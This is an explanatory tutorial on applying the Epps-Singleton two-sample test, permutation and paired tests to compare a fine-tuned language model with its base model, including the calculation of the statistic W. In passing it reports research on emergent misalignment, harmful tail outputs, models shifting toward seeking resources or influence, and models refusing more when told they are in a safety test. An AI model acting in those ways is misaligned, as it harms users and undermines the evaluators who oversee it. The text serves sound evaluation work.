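# Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model using the Epps-Singleton test and corrections for multiple comparisons

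## The question the test answers

The Epps-Singleton test is a statistical test of whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution. T. W. Epps and K. J. Singleton published it in 1986. Experimental economists have used it to compare groups of people, and researchers who work on large language models can use it to check whether further training changed a model's outputs. The base model is the model before that training (it may already be a chat assistant), and the fine-tuned model is the same model afterwards. The numbers are scores, one for each output, such as a judge's rating from 0 to 100, a length in words, or a pass/fail mark. Researchers usually compare several fine-tuned models on several kinds of score, so they also need a correction for multiple comparisons, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

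### Why two batches of outputs differ anyway

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidate, and at any temperature above zero the same prompt can produce different answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this affects refusals by sending 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, 12% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, had answers with different labels across the five tries. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to inconsistency in the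 labelling model and, probably, to rounding in the graphics processors.

Averages over many prompts vary less than single answers. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports running each benchmark three times and changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Almost 90% of the results moved by less than one point, but on a benchmark of only 100 questions, the standard deviation across runs (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average run) reached 4.2 points. The choice of prompts also adds chance variation. For programs that a test suite can mark exactly right or wrong, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) attributes almost all the uncertainty in a score to which problems the benchmark contains and which programs the model happens to write.

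Miller (2024) concluded in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments, and complained that the field mostly printed the highest number in bold without testing it. Chandrahas (2026) makes much the same complaint in *evalci*, and points out that one model, sampled twice, can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. So a fine-tuned model that averages 74 where its base averaged 77 has not necessarily changed. The evaluator needs to know how much two batches from the base model alone would differ.

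A model's performance also varies when it is retrained, and resampling answers from one trained version won't reveal that variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one model three times on the same Greek reasoning data, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. All three answered at temperature zero, so the spread came from training rather than from sampling. Comparing one such version with its base therefore doesn't show whether the same training recipe would have the same effect a second time.

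### From prompts to two samples

To compare the models statistically, an evaluator sends prompts to both, scores each output, and gets two lists of numbers. Statisticians call each list a sample.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) follow this chain in a benchmark for emergent misalignment, the tendency of models to misbehave on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code. They draw ten answers to each free-form prompt at temperature 1.0. Two judge models score every answer from 0 (the strongest form of the bad behaviour) to 100 (fully aligned). Domingues and colleagues then add a step, counting the coherent answers that score below 30 and reporting their share as a rate.

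A test on distributions skips that last step and compares the scores themselves, so it can detect large changes that don't affect the share below 30. For example, if fine-tuning moved a thousand answers from 95 to 35, that share would stay the same.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

The distribution of a model's scores describes which scores the model produces and how often. It can't be observed directly, only through a sample, which is a limited number of draws from it. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the common practice of asking a model once, altering the input, asking again, and comparing the two answers. This compares only one draw from each distribution, so it shows little about how the distributions relate. A better-posed version is the two-sample problem of deciding whether two distributions are the same,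 given a sample from each. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) frame the comparison of language models this way to catch companies that serve an altered version of a published model.

In a small example, an evaluator draws eight prompts at random from a large pool, sends four to the base model and the other four to the fine-tuned model, and scores one answer to each prompt. The base model's answers score 71, 78, 84 and 90. The fine-tuned model's answers score 35, 42, 55 and 60, all below the base model's lowest score.

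The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that both models' scores come from one distribution. If it is true, the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" are arbitrary, and any four of the eight scores were equally likely to carry the fine-tuned label. There are 70 ways to pick four scores out of eight, and only two of them, the four lowest and the four highest, separate the models completely. A split this clean therefore has probability 2 in 70, or about 0.029, if the null hypothesis is true. This is the p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) give essentially this definition in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written on behalf of the American Statistical Association, and warn that a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect or its importance.

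Suppose the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.05. Sometimes this will happen when the two models are identical, which is called a false rejection. With four scores per model, the p-value is below 0.05 only if every score from one model is higher than every score from the other. The next most lopsided ranking has a p-value of 4 in 70, or about 0.057. False rejections therefore occur in about 3% of comparisons between identical models with four scores each.

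Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a given difference exists. For example, fine-tuning might give each answer a four-in-five chance of scoring below anything the base model produces, and otherwise leave its score as before. This is a large difference, but the test detects it only about half the time, because a single ordinary answer among the four is usually enough to prevent the complete separation between samples that the test needs in order to reject. With samples this small, a failure to reject is weak evidence that nothing changed, and larger samples would increase the power.

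The Epps-Singleton test computes a statistic called W instead of counting splits, but all these terms keep their meaning.

### Same mean, different shape

The question in the toy example was which model scored higher. Fine-tuning can also change a model drastically without changing its average score. For example, a histogram of 100 scores from a base model might have a single hump, with 25 answers at 70, 50 at 80 and 25 at 90, for a mean of 80. If the fine-tuned model has 20 answers at 0 and 80 at 100, its mean is also 80. A comparison of averages would show no change, although one answer in five now has the lowest possible score. A third histogram, with 95 answers at 84 and five at 4, has the same mean again, but most of the answers have improved slightly.

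Those five answers may be the ones a safety evaluator cares about most. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each at temperature zero. When it gave 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1.0, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Ten thousand answers is very few for a popular product. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million harm happens about once a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers compare candidate models by their tail risk as well as their benchmark averages. A two-sample test only helps when bad answers are common enough to turn up in the samples,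 and a few hundred outputs are unlikely to contain even one example of a one-in-a-million harm.

The all-or-nothing pattern also occurs in real models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave four model families a 30-item moral questionnaire. Each model answered in the roles of 100 characters, ten times per item, on a scale from 0 to 5. The base version of GPT-4o chose an endpoint, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it did so in 73%. A control model fine-tuned on secure code reached 48%, so some of the shift comes from fine-tuning itself. On a second questionnaire, about personality, the control stayed close to the base model: the rates were 29.8% for the base model, 27.1% for the control and 60.4% for the insecure-code model. Comparing averages is a poor way to detect this kind of change, because moves toward opposite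 ends of the scale partly cancel.

### A test for any kind of difference

Epps and Singleton designed their procedure as an omnibus test, one that tests for any kind of difference between two distributions, whether in level, spread or shape. Goerg and Kaiser (2009), in *Nonparametric testing of distributions*, later wrote a version for the statistics package Stata and explained the method to economists. SciPy, a free scientific library for Python, added the test in version 1.3.0 as *epps_singleton_2samp*. According to SciPy's documentation, the test has an advantage over the better-known Kolmogorov-Smirnov test because it does not assume a continuous distribution. This matters when scoring language models because judges often give ratings in whole numbers.

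Goerg and Kaiser illustrate the omnibus idea with an experiment in which 20 people in Germany and 20 in China each chose how much of a stake of 10 to send to a partner. Thirteen of the German participants sent between 2 and 5, compared with only five of the Chinese participants, whose other choices were spread over the rest of the scale. A Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to score higher than the other, gave a p-value of 0.39, while the Epps-Singleton test gave 0.064. Goerg and Kaiser treat the second result as significant, but it is significant only at the 10% level, not the more usual 5%, so the example is more useful for showing what kind of difference the test can detect than as evidence about the two countries.

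*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the Epps-Singleton test to hallucination scores because the test can detect differences in shape, tails or the number of peaks that simpler tests might miss. But a rejection does not show how the distributions differ.

### What "different" can mean

The Epps-Singleton test checks whether a fine-tuned model's scores differ from its base model's. It does not check whether they differ in a particular way or whether the model now behaves differently, though someone who says that fine-tuning changed a model may mean either of these.

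It is often easy to detect a difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code, then compared it with the original on the unrelated task of continuing Wikipedia passages. Their test, which compares the text itself rather than scores, detected the fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the training data. If fine-tuning affects output so unrelated to the training data, a researcher with enough outputs should expect to reject the null hypothesis fairly often, even when the change has no practical importance.

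Finding out how the scores differ requires going back to the data. Costa and Vicente measured the size of their shift with a quantity that has no direction, so they needed the histograms to see that the answers had moved to the ends of the scale. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for a description in words. One language model reads outputs from the base and altered models on the same prompts and proposes a difference. A second model must then use that description to tell the two models' outputs apart on prompts the first was not given. When Pope and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, about 108 of 135 proposed differences passed this test on one collection of prompts.

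It is harder still to tell whether behaviour changed, because a score can change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour it is meant to measure. For example, a model that has only become less competent may also score worse on honesty. Domingues and colleagues therefore measure coherence, refusals and general capability alongside misalignment. For twelve of their thirteen training sets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. They score eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and find that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate can have very different profiles across the eight. If one such model had become deceptive and another had started to give dangerous advice, a test on the overall score alone could reject the null hypothesis for both without showing which behaviour had changed in each.

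## Turning model outputs into two valid samples

An evaluator first chooses the prompts, the score, the number of runs (sampled answers) per prompt, and the decoding settings, such as temperature and maximum length. Poor choices can make the Epps-Singleton test reject the null hypothesis for two identical models or miss a large change.

### Prompts and decoding settings

The prompts determine what kind of use the result applies to. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger pool, and the evaluator usually cares about the pool. But prompt sets can be unrepresentative. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against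 the real queries. A change in scores on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

Both models should answer under the same settings, because a different temperature can change the scores of an unchanged model. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true/false questions at temperature 1, and its probability of being right varies uniformly across questions from one third to 1. On average, it gets two thirds of them right. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer and gets three quarters right. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that lower temperature.

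Reasoning settings can matter far more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared a Qwen model fine-tuned on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, with a version fine-tuned only on correct advice. Both models answered questions about whether they would seek extra resources or influence. They gave acceptable answers about equally often with step-by-step reasoning on, but with it off, the model trained on harmful advice gave them 30 percentage points less often. The unmodified model's results also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances.

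Commercial models can also change over time. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict people's survey answers. When they repeated a prompt one to two months later, two of the models gave a noticeably different distribution of predictions on one question. Collecting both samples in the same period is therefore safer.

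### Fixing the score in advance

The same judge, with the same instructions, should score both models, and the evaluator should decide how to score answers before seeing any results. Reasonable scoring methods can usually lead to different conclusions. For example, some judges may favour long or neatly formatted answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites a re-evaluation of research that used language models to label text. When the labelling model and its prompt varied, 31% of the hypotheses tested led to incorrect conclusions. Someone who chose the settings deliberately could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

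An evaluator can do the same thing accidentally by trying several judge prompts and keeping the one with the smallest p-value. That p-value is not valid, because a p-value is defined for a single test chosen beforehand.

Researchers can explore first and then test on new data. Kaplan first ran a preliminary test of seven kinds of behaviour, picked the two that had changed most, and wrote new questions for both. Fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points in the preliminary run and by 12 on the new questions. The preliminary estimate was very uncertain, so this difference could be chance, but some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks a measure because it showed a large effect. Kaplan also fixed the main comparison before each experiment and labelled later analyses as exploratory.

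The choice of score also limits which differences the test can detect. If every answer is scored pass or fail, two distributions can differ only in their pass rates. Kaplan's main score was a yes/no label. This can miss replies that are still acceptable but more self-serving than before, so a second judge also rated many of the replies from 1 to 7.

### Why 1,040 scores are not 1,040 observations

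Goerg and Kaiser state that the test requires observations to be independent "both within and across samples". Knowing one of the base model's scores should not help the evaluator predict the base model's other scores (independence within a sample) or any of the fine-tuned model's scores (independence across samples).

Repeated runs of the same prompt violate the requirement that scores within a sample be independent. Suppose a model answers 208 prompts five times each, for 1,040 scores. If its first answer to a hard prompt scores low, the other four probably will too, so they add less information than answers to four new prompts would.

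Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per prompt and r is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. The average of m independent scores has 1/m of the variance of a single score. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)r, because each score shares some of its variation with the other m − 1. With m = 5 and r = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,040 scores amount to 1,040 / 3.4, or about 306, effective observations. There would be 1,040 if r were 0 and only 208, one per prompt, if r were 1. With r = 0.6, even an unlimited number of runs on these prompts would be worth only about 347 independent scores.

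A correlation of 0.6 is high compared with other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which applies the same formula to students in seminar groups, puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. For language models, however, 0.6 is at the low end of the range reported in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where models wrote programs for the same problems five times at temperature 0.3. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. They were this high because models passed all five tries or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. At the median correlation, 1,040 scores carry as much information as about 262 independent ones.

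Asking a judge to rate the same answer many times has a similar problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected ten ratings per item from seven models. On the main part of their benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

If the evaluator ignores all this, the test can give far too many false rejections. Suppose two identical models each answer their own set of 208 prompts five times, and the evaluator enters all the scores. The statistic W then comes out about 3.4 times too large on average, and a test meant to reject 5% of the time rejects about 59% of the time. (This uses the test's standard reference curve for ratings with many possible values, and assumes that the transformed scores used to compute W are also correlated at 0.6.)

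Miller applied the standard correction to language model evaluations in 2024. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, so its questions come in groups, as repeated runs do. Miller found that allowing for these groups tripled the standard error (the typical sampling error of an average). Kaur asks evaluators to report the number of runs per prompt, the correlation and the effective sample size, but warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation. An evaluator can't put an effective sample size of 306 into a formula that expects a count of independent trials, so the analysis has to change.

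### Choosing the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is whatever the evaluator counts as one observation. Kaur uses Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2 to show why reports should state it. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of the prompts. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't report how many of the responses to those four prompts were harmful. The 2025 study of noise-augmented fine-tuning also doesn't state its unit.

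Sometimes even a prompt is too small to count as an independent unit. Kaplan's self-interest test has 180 prompts, made up of six wordings of each of 30 questions, and Kaplan counts the 30 questions as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. By that rule, one set of 195 prompt identifiers contains only 75 units. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual corrections for grouped data still underestimate the uncertainty when there are few groups.

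### One run, one average, or all the runs

The simplest remedy is to keep one run per prompt, chosen by a rule set in advance, such as always taking the first. This leaves 208 scores per model, which have the same distribution as the original scores and are independent if the prompts are. It also discards four fifths of the answers. If new prompts are cheap, it is better to run 1,040 different prompts once each, which takes the same number of runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* estimates that, for measuring one model's score, repeated runs become worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as generating an answer.

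A second option is to average the five runs and enter one mean per prompt. Miller recommends this for comparing averages, and it uses every answer. But a test of distributions would then compare the prompt means instead of the individual scores, and these can be distributed very differently. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a one-in-five chance of scoring 0 on any answer and otherwise scores 100. With five runs on each of 208 prompts, about 68 prompts will average 100, about 85 will average 80, and about 43 will average 60. The means form roughly a single peak around 80, and almost none are 0, although about a fifth of the individual answers score 0 and the rest score 100.

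Averaging can also create a difference where single answers show none. Another model might always score 0 on a fifth of the prompts and 100 on the rest. Its individual scores have the same distribution as the first model's, but its prompt averages are all 0 or 100, so a test on averages would easily detect a difference that doesn't exist between single answers. An evaluator who cares how often users get a terrible answer should compare single answers. Averages are more useful for finding out whether the model's answers to some prompts have become reliably bad.

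The same issue arises with other summaries. Huang and Lee took the most common of ten predictions for each survey respondent, then repeated the analysis twice, with one randomly chosen run per respondent and with all runs pooled. All 24 of their main comparisons of distributions kept the same direction.

A permutation test avoids the choice by keeping all 1,040 scores and finding the p-value by reshuffling, without the standard curve. Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell (2022), in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics*, describe the basic version, in which each pair of results either stays as it is or swaps between the two systems, with equal probability. For repeated runs, the evaluator swaps whole prompts:

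1. Compute W from the real scores.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. On tails, give the base model's five scores to the fine-tuned model and the other way round.
3. Compute W again from the relabelled scores.
4. Repeat the last two steps 9,999 times. The p-value is the share of all 10,000 values of W, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

Reshuffling keeps each set of five scores together, so the reshuffled data have the same correlation within prompts as the real data. The test assumes that the two sets of five scores would be interchangeable if fine-tuning had no effect.

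*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that set up software environments, applies this method to families of tasks. The test swaps the labels of a whole family at once, so its 14 families give 16,384 possible assignments, few enough to try them all. In a comparison of two Gemini models, 24 assignments produced a difference at least as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.0015. With 208 prompts, the number of assignments has 63 digits, so the evaluator has to sample them. With five families, there are only 32 assignments. Swapping every label leaves W unchanged, so the p-value can never be lower than 2 in 32, or 0.0625.

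The reshuffled items also have to be interchangeable. Some scores measure how similar one output is to another, so a single output can contribute to several scores. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* therefore reshuffles the outputs themselves and then recomputes the similarities.

### When both models answer the same prompts

Evaluators usually send the same prompts to both models, so the two samples are not independent. A prompt that is hard for the base model is probably hard for the fine-tuned model too. Reordering either sample does not change the Epps-Singleton statistic W, so the test does not use the information about which outputs came from the same prompt.

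Sharing prompts tends to make the test reject too rarely, whereas repeating runs tends to make it reject too often. Let c be the correlation between a base score and a fine-tuned score on the same prompt. The variance of the difference between the models' averages is then 1 + (m − 1)r − mc times what it would be if all the scores were independent. With five runs per prompt (m = 5) and r = 0.6, this is 3.4 − 5c. If the two models are identical, c is also 0.6 and the result is 0.4, so W is too small and false rejections almost never happen, but the test also loses power to detect real changes. If fine-tuning leaves the overall distribution alone but changes which prompts are hard, c may fall below 0.48, which makes false rejections too common. An evaluator who pools all the runs can't tell whether the p-value is too high or too low without estimating c. Using one run or one average per prompt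 removes the repetition but leaves the correlation between the models, so the standard p-value is usually too high. Swapping the model labels within whole prompts accounts for both the repetition and the correlation.

The evaluator could make the samples independent by sending each prompt to only one of the models, chosen at random. But giving both models the same prompts is useful because it allows a paired test, which uses the difference between the models' scores on each prompt, so variation in difficulty cancels out. If fine-tuning lowers every score by about 3 points, and scores range from 0 to 100 across prompts, the two histograms look almost the same, even though the fine-tuned model scores lower on nearly every prompt.

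*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half of the problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Either pairing or averaging over many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

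Extra runs are much more valuable in a paired comparison than in scoring a single model. Wang's result is therefore compatible with *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, which found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a typical model's score by only 14%. Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from which problems are in the benchmark, and repetition can't reduce that. Pairing removes much of it, and the larger part of what remains is often the randomness of individual answers, which repetition does reduce.

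A paired test is the better choice when both models answered the same prompts and the question is whether scores went up or down. For numerical scores, the evaluator can use the same swapping procedure with the average difference in place of W. For pass/fail scores, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which ignores prompts that got the same label both times and checks whether the other labels changed more often in one direction than the other. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether models refuse more harmful requests when told that they are in a safety test. Refusals rose for all 24 combinations of model and language, significantly in 23. An unpaired test makes more sense when the two sets of prompts don't match, as in logs from before and after an update, or when the evaluator cares about the overall mix of scores.

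### Identical distributions, different answers

In an extreme case, the base model answers prompts 1 to 104 correctly and prompts 105 to 208 incorrectly, and the fine-tuned model does the reverse. Each model's list contains 104 ones and 104 zeros. The distributions are identical, so W is zero and the p-value is 1, even though the result on every prompt has changed.

The evaluator needs to measure how often the two models disagree and compare this with how often the base model disagrees with itself. If two runs of the base model give the same result on 95% of prompts, a fine-tuned model that never gives the base model's result has clearly changed. Kaplan collected the data for such a check by having every model answer every question twice. An ordinary paired test would miss the change here. McNemar's test would count 104 changes in each direction and find no net change, and swapping labels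 within whole prompts and recomputing W would also give a p-value of 1.

With several runs per prompt, the evaluator can turn this into a formal test by shuffling individual answers. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance of the code they write, tests whether the models differ at all by shuffling which model wrote which solution to the same problem in the same programming language. An evaluator could similarly square the gap between the two models' averages on each prompt, add up the squares, and count how often shuffling the ten answers within each prompt gives a total at least as large. Swapping the two models' entire sets of answers to a prompt wouldn't work here, because it leaves every squared gap the same.

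Real cases are less extreme, but Huang and Lee found that agreement on individual items can improve while fit to the distribution gets worse. Their models predicted how 340 respondents to a 2022 US survey answered two questions about vaccines. One asked how much confidence they had in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. Rewriting the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents by 0.046, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But it also moved the model's distribution of answers further from the real one, by 0.036 on a scale where 1 means shifting every answer by one category. For the other two models, the formal prompt brought the distribution closer.

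Claude's agreement measure rose because the spread and average of its predictions changed, even though its average squared error went up slightly. On the other question, about whether vaccines are safe, several prompt changes clearly improved the distributions, but no change in individual agreement remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

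## Computing the Epps-Singleton statistic

Suppose an evaluator has two lists of independent scores, n₁ from the base model and n₂ from the fine-tuned model. The Epps-Singleton test compares them through averages of cosines and sines, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of scores below each value. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Pool all the scores and find s, the semi-interquartile range, which is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.
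2. Divide 0.4 and 0.8 by s to get t₁ and t₂.
3. Turn each score x into four numbers: cos t₁x, sin t₁x, cos t₂x and sin t₂x.
4. Average each of the four over each model's scores.
5. Subtract the second model's averages from the first's. The four differences form a vector, G.
6. Estimate Ω, a four-by-four matrix that describes how much the four differences vary by chance and how they vary together.
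7. Compute W = (n₁ + n₂) G′ Ω⁺ G, and read the p-value from the chi-squared curve whose degrees of freedom equal the rank of Ω.

Here G′ is G written as a row instead of a column, and Ω⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Ω. Multiplying by Ω⁺ works like dividing by Ω. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the four differences can vary, so it is at most four.

### Wrapping scores around a circle

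The product t₁x acts as an angle, and its cosine and sine are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Goerg and Kaiser, following Epps, describe the distribution of scores as wrapped around this circle, with the two averages giving its centre of mass. The centre of mass lies near the edge of the circle if the scores are close together and nearer the middle if they are spread widely.

For judge ratings with s = 10, t₁ is 0.04, so the rating range from 0 to 100 covers 4 radians, about two thirds of the circle. At t₂, the same range covers about one and a quarter turns.

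The position of the centre of mass, as a function of t, is the empirical characteristic function. Two distributions are the same if their characteristic functions are equal at every t, but the test checks only two values of t.

Dividing by s makes W independent of the units, so rescaling ratings from a 0 to 1 scale to a 0 to 100 scale does not change it. Adding a constant to every score also leaves W unchanged, because it only rotates the points around the circle.

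### How Epps and Singleton chose 0.4 and 0.8

The theory works for many choices of t, so Epps and Singleton chose theirs by simulation. They used 30 pairs of samples from nine families of distributions: normal, uniform, Cauchy, Laplace, symmetric stable, gamma, Poisson, binomial and negative binomial. According to *Gaining confidence on the correct realization of arbitrary quantum computations* (2023), they looked for the number of points and the values of t that gave good average power over these pairs. They chose two points, 0.4 and 0.8.

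The default values of t, 0.4 and 0.8, are a compromise over 30 cases. They may not be the best choice for judge ratings that pile up at 0 and 100, which don't resemble the usual members of those families. Goerg and Kaiser recommend keeping the defaults except when calibrating the test for a specific task. An evaluator who calibrates it should choose t on separate data, for the same reason as with judge prompts.

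For any fixed pair of t values, two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree at both values. The test then can't reliably detect the difference, however many scores it uses. *Efficient Nonparametric Smoothness Estimation* (2016) makes this objection to tests at fixed values of t. Several later tests avoid the problem by adding up the weighted difference between the characteristic functions over all t, as *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes.

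### Why the full covariance matters

G consists of differences between averages, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal for large samples, with mean zero if the null hypothesis is true. We still need to decide how large G must be to count as surprising.

Let S₁ and S₂ be the covariance matrices of the four transformed scores within each sample. Each has the variances of the four components on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The estimate of Ω is

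Ω = ((n₁ + n₂)/n₁) S₁ + ((n₁ + n₂)/n₂) S₂.

The factor n₁ + n₂ cancels when this goes into the formula for W, which leaves

W = G′ (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂)⁺ G.

W is the four-dimensional version of the squared difference between two averages divided by its squared standard error. *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* (2015) groups it with Hotelling's T², the standard extension of the t-test to several variables. Under the null hypothesis, W behaves like a sum of r squared independent standard normal variables, where r is the rank of Ω. Such a sum has a chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom.

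The components of G carry overlapping information. Since t₂ is twice t₁, the cosine and sine at t₂ depend entirely on those at t₁. For example, cos t₂x equals 2(cos t₁x)² − 1. Dividing each squared component of G by its own variance and adding up the results would be simpler, but it would ignore this overlap.

For pass/fail scores, the simpler formula can make the p-value much too small. Suppose 60% of the base model's 200 answers pass, against 50% of the fine-tuned model's 200. All four components then measure the same difference in pass rates, and each has a standardised square of 4.08. Adding them gives 16.3, which has a p-value of 0.003 under a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. Using the full covariance matrix accounts for the perfect correlation between the components, so W is 4.08 with one degree of freedom, and the p-value is 0.043. At the 5% level, the simpler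 formula would reject the null hypothesis for identical models about 12% of the time.

Some sources give simplified formulas. The one in *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, weights each t separately and has no covariance terms. The resulting sum does not in general follow the chi-squared distribution the paper assigns to it, so the formula is unsuitable for implementing the test.

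The full formula also has two versions. The one above, which SciPy uses, weights each covariance matrix by the size of its sample. The quantum computing paper gives both matrices equal weight. The two versions agree only when the samples are the same size or the matrices are equal.

### A worked example with 20 people

Epps and Singleton illustrated the test with a 1968 experiment by Delse and Feather on whether people can control their salivation. Twenty people tried to produce more saliva at one light signal and less at another. Ten heard a tone for each drop, and the other ten, the control group, did not. Each person's score is the average number of drops after "increase" signals minus the average after "decrease" signals.

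Goerg and Kaiser give the scores, which run from highest to lowest here:

- With the tone: 8.60, 8.38, 7.74, 5.00, 4.29, 3.71, 3.25, 2.48, −0.15, −1.15
- Control: 12.07, 2.69, 2.55, 1.73, 0.73, 0.46, 0.35, −0.35, −0.37, −0.94

Goerg and Kaiser use s = 2.05, which gives t₁ = 0.195 and t₂ = 0.390. For the person who scored 5.00, the two angles are 0.976 and 1.951 radians, so the four numbers are 0.56, 0.83, −0.37 and 0.93. Doing the same for everyone and averaging gives:

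| | cos t₁x | sin t₁x | cos t₂x | sin t₂x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tone | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| Control | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Difference (G) | −0.24 | 0.40 | −0.82 | 0.27 |

The largest difference is in cos t₂x. Most control scores are close to zero, where the cosine is close to 1, while in the other group the angle t₂x extends much further from zero.

Combining G with its covariance matrix gives a raw W of 25.18. Because the samples are small, Epps and Singleton multiply this by a correction factor of 0.601, which leaves W = 15.14. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.0044.

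Other programs give slightly different values of W because there are several conventions for finding a percentile that falls between two scores. SciPy's default convention gives s = 2.12 and W = 15.16 here, with the same p-value to two significant figures. A comment in SciPy's test file gives this reason for the mismatch with the published value.

The published value also seems to contain a slip. The 1986 paper prints s = 1.95, and Goerg and Kaiser correct this to 2.05, the value that reproduces W = 15.14. Pooled quartiles of 0.10 and 4.00 would account for both numbers, since half their difference is 1.95 and half their sum is 2.05. *R/esomnibus.R*, from an implementation in the statistics language R, marks a formula in the 1986 appendix as invalid; the formula adds the quartiles instead of subtracting them. The original program therefore probably used the wrong scale, though this hardly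 affects the result in this example.

The choice of program matters much more when the defaults differ. The R implementation leaves out the small-sample correction by default, and it divides by n − 1 instead of n when it estimates the covariances. On the salivation data, its default settings give W = 22.7 and a p-value of about 0.00015, roughly thirty times smaller than SciPy's. A report should therefore include the program, its version, and whether the correction was on.

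### The small-sample correction and the jump at 25

The chi-squared curve is only an approximation, and in small samples W tends to be too large. Epps and Singleton ran simulations of 1,000 trials each at various sample sizes and error levels to find how much they had to shrink W to keep false rejections within the chosen level. They then fitted a formula to the results:

C = 1 / (1 + (n₁ + n₂)^−0.45 + 10.1(n₁^−1.7 + n₂^−1.7)).

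With five scores per model, the minimum that SciPy accepts, C is 0.375, so the correction removes more than half of W. C rises to 0.601 with ten scores per model and 0.790 with 24.

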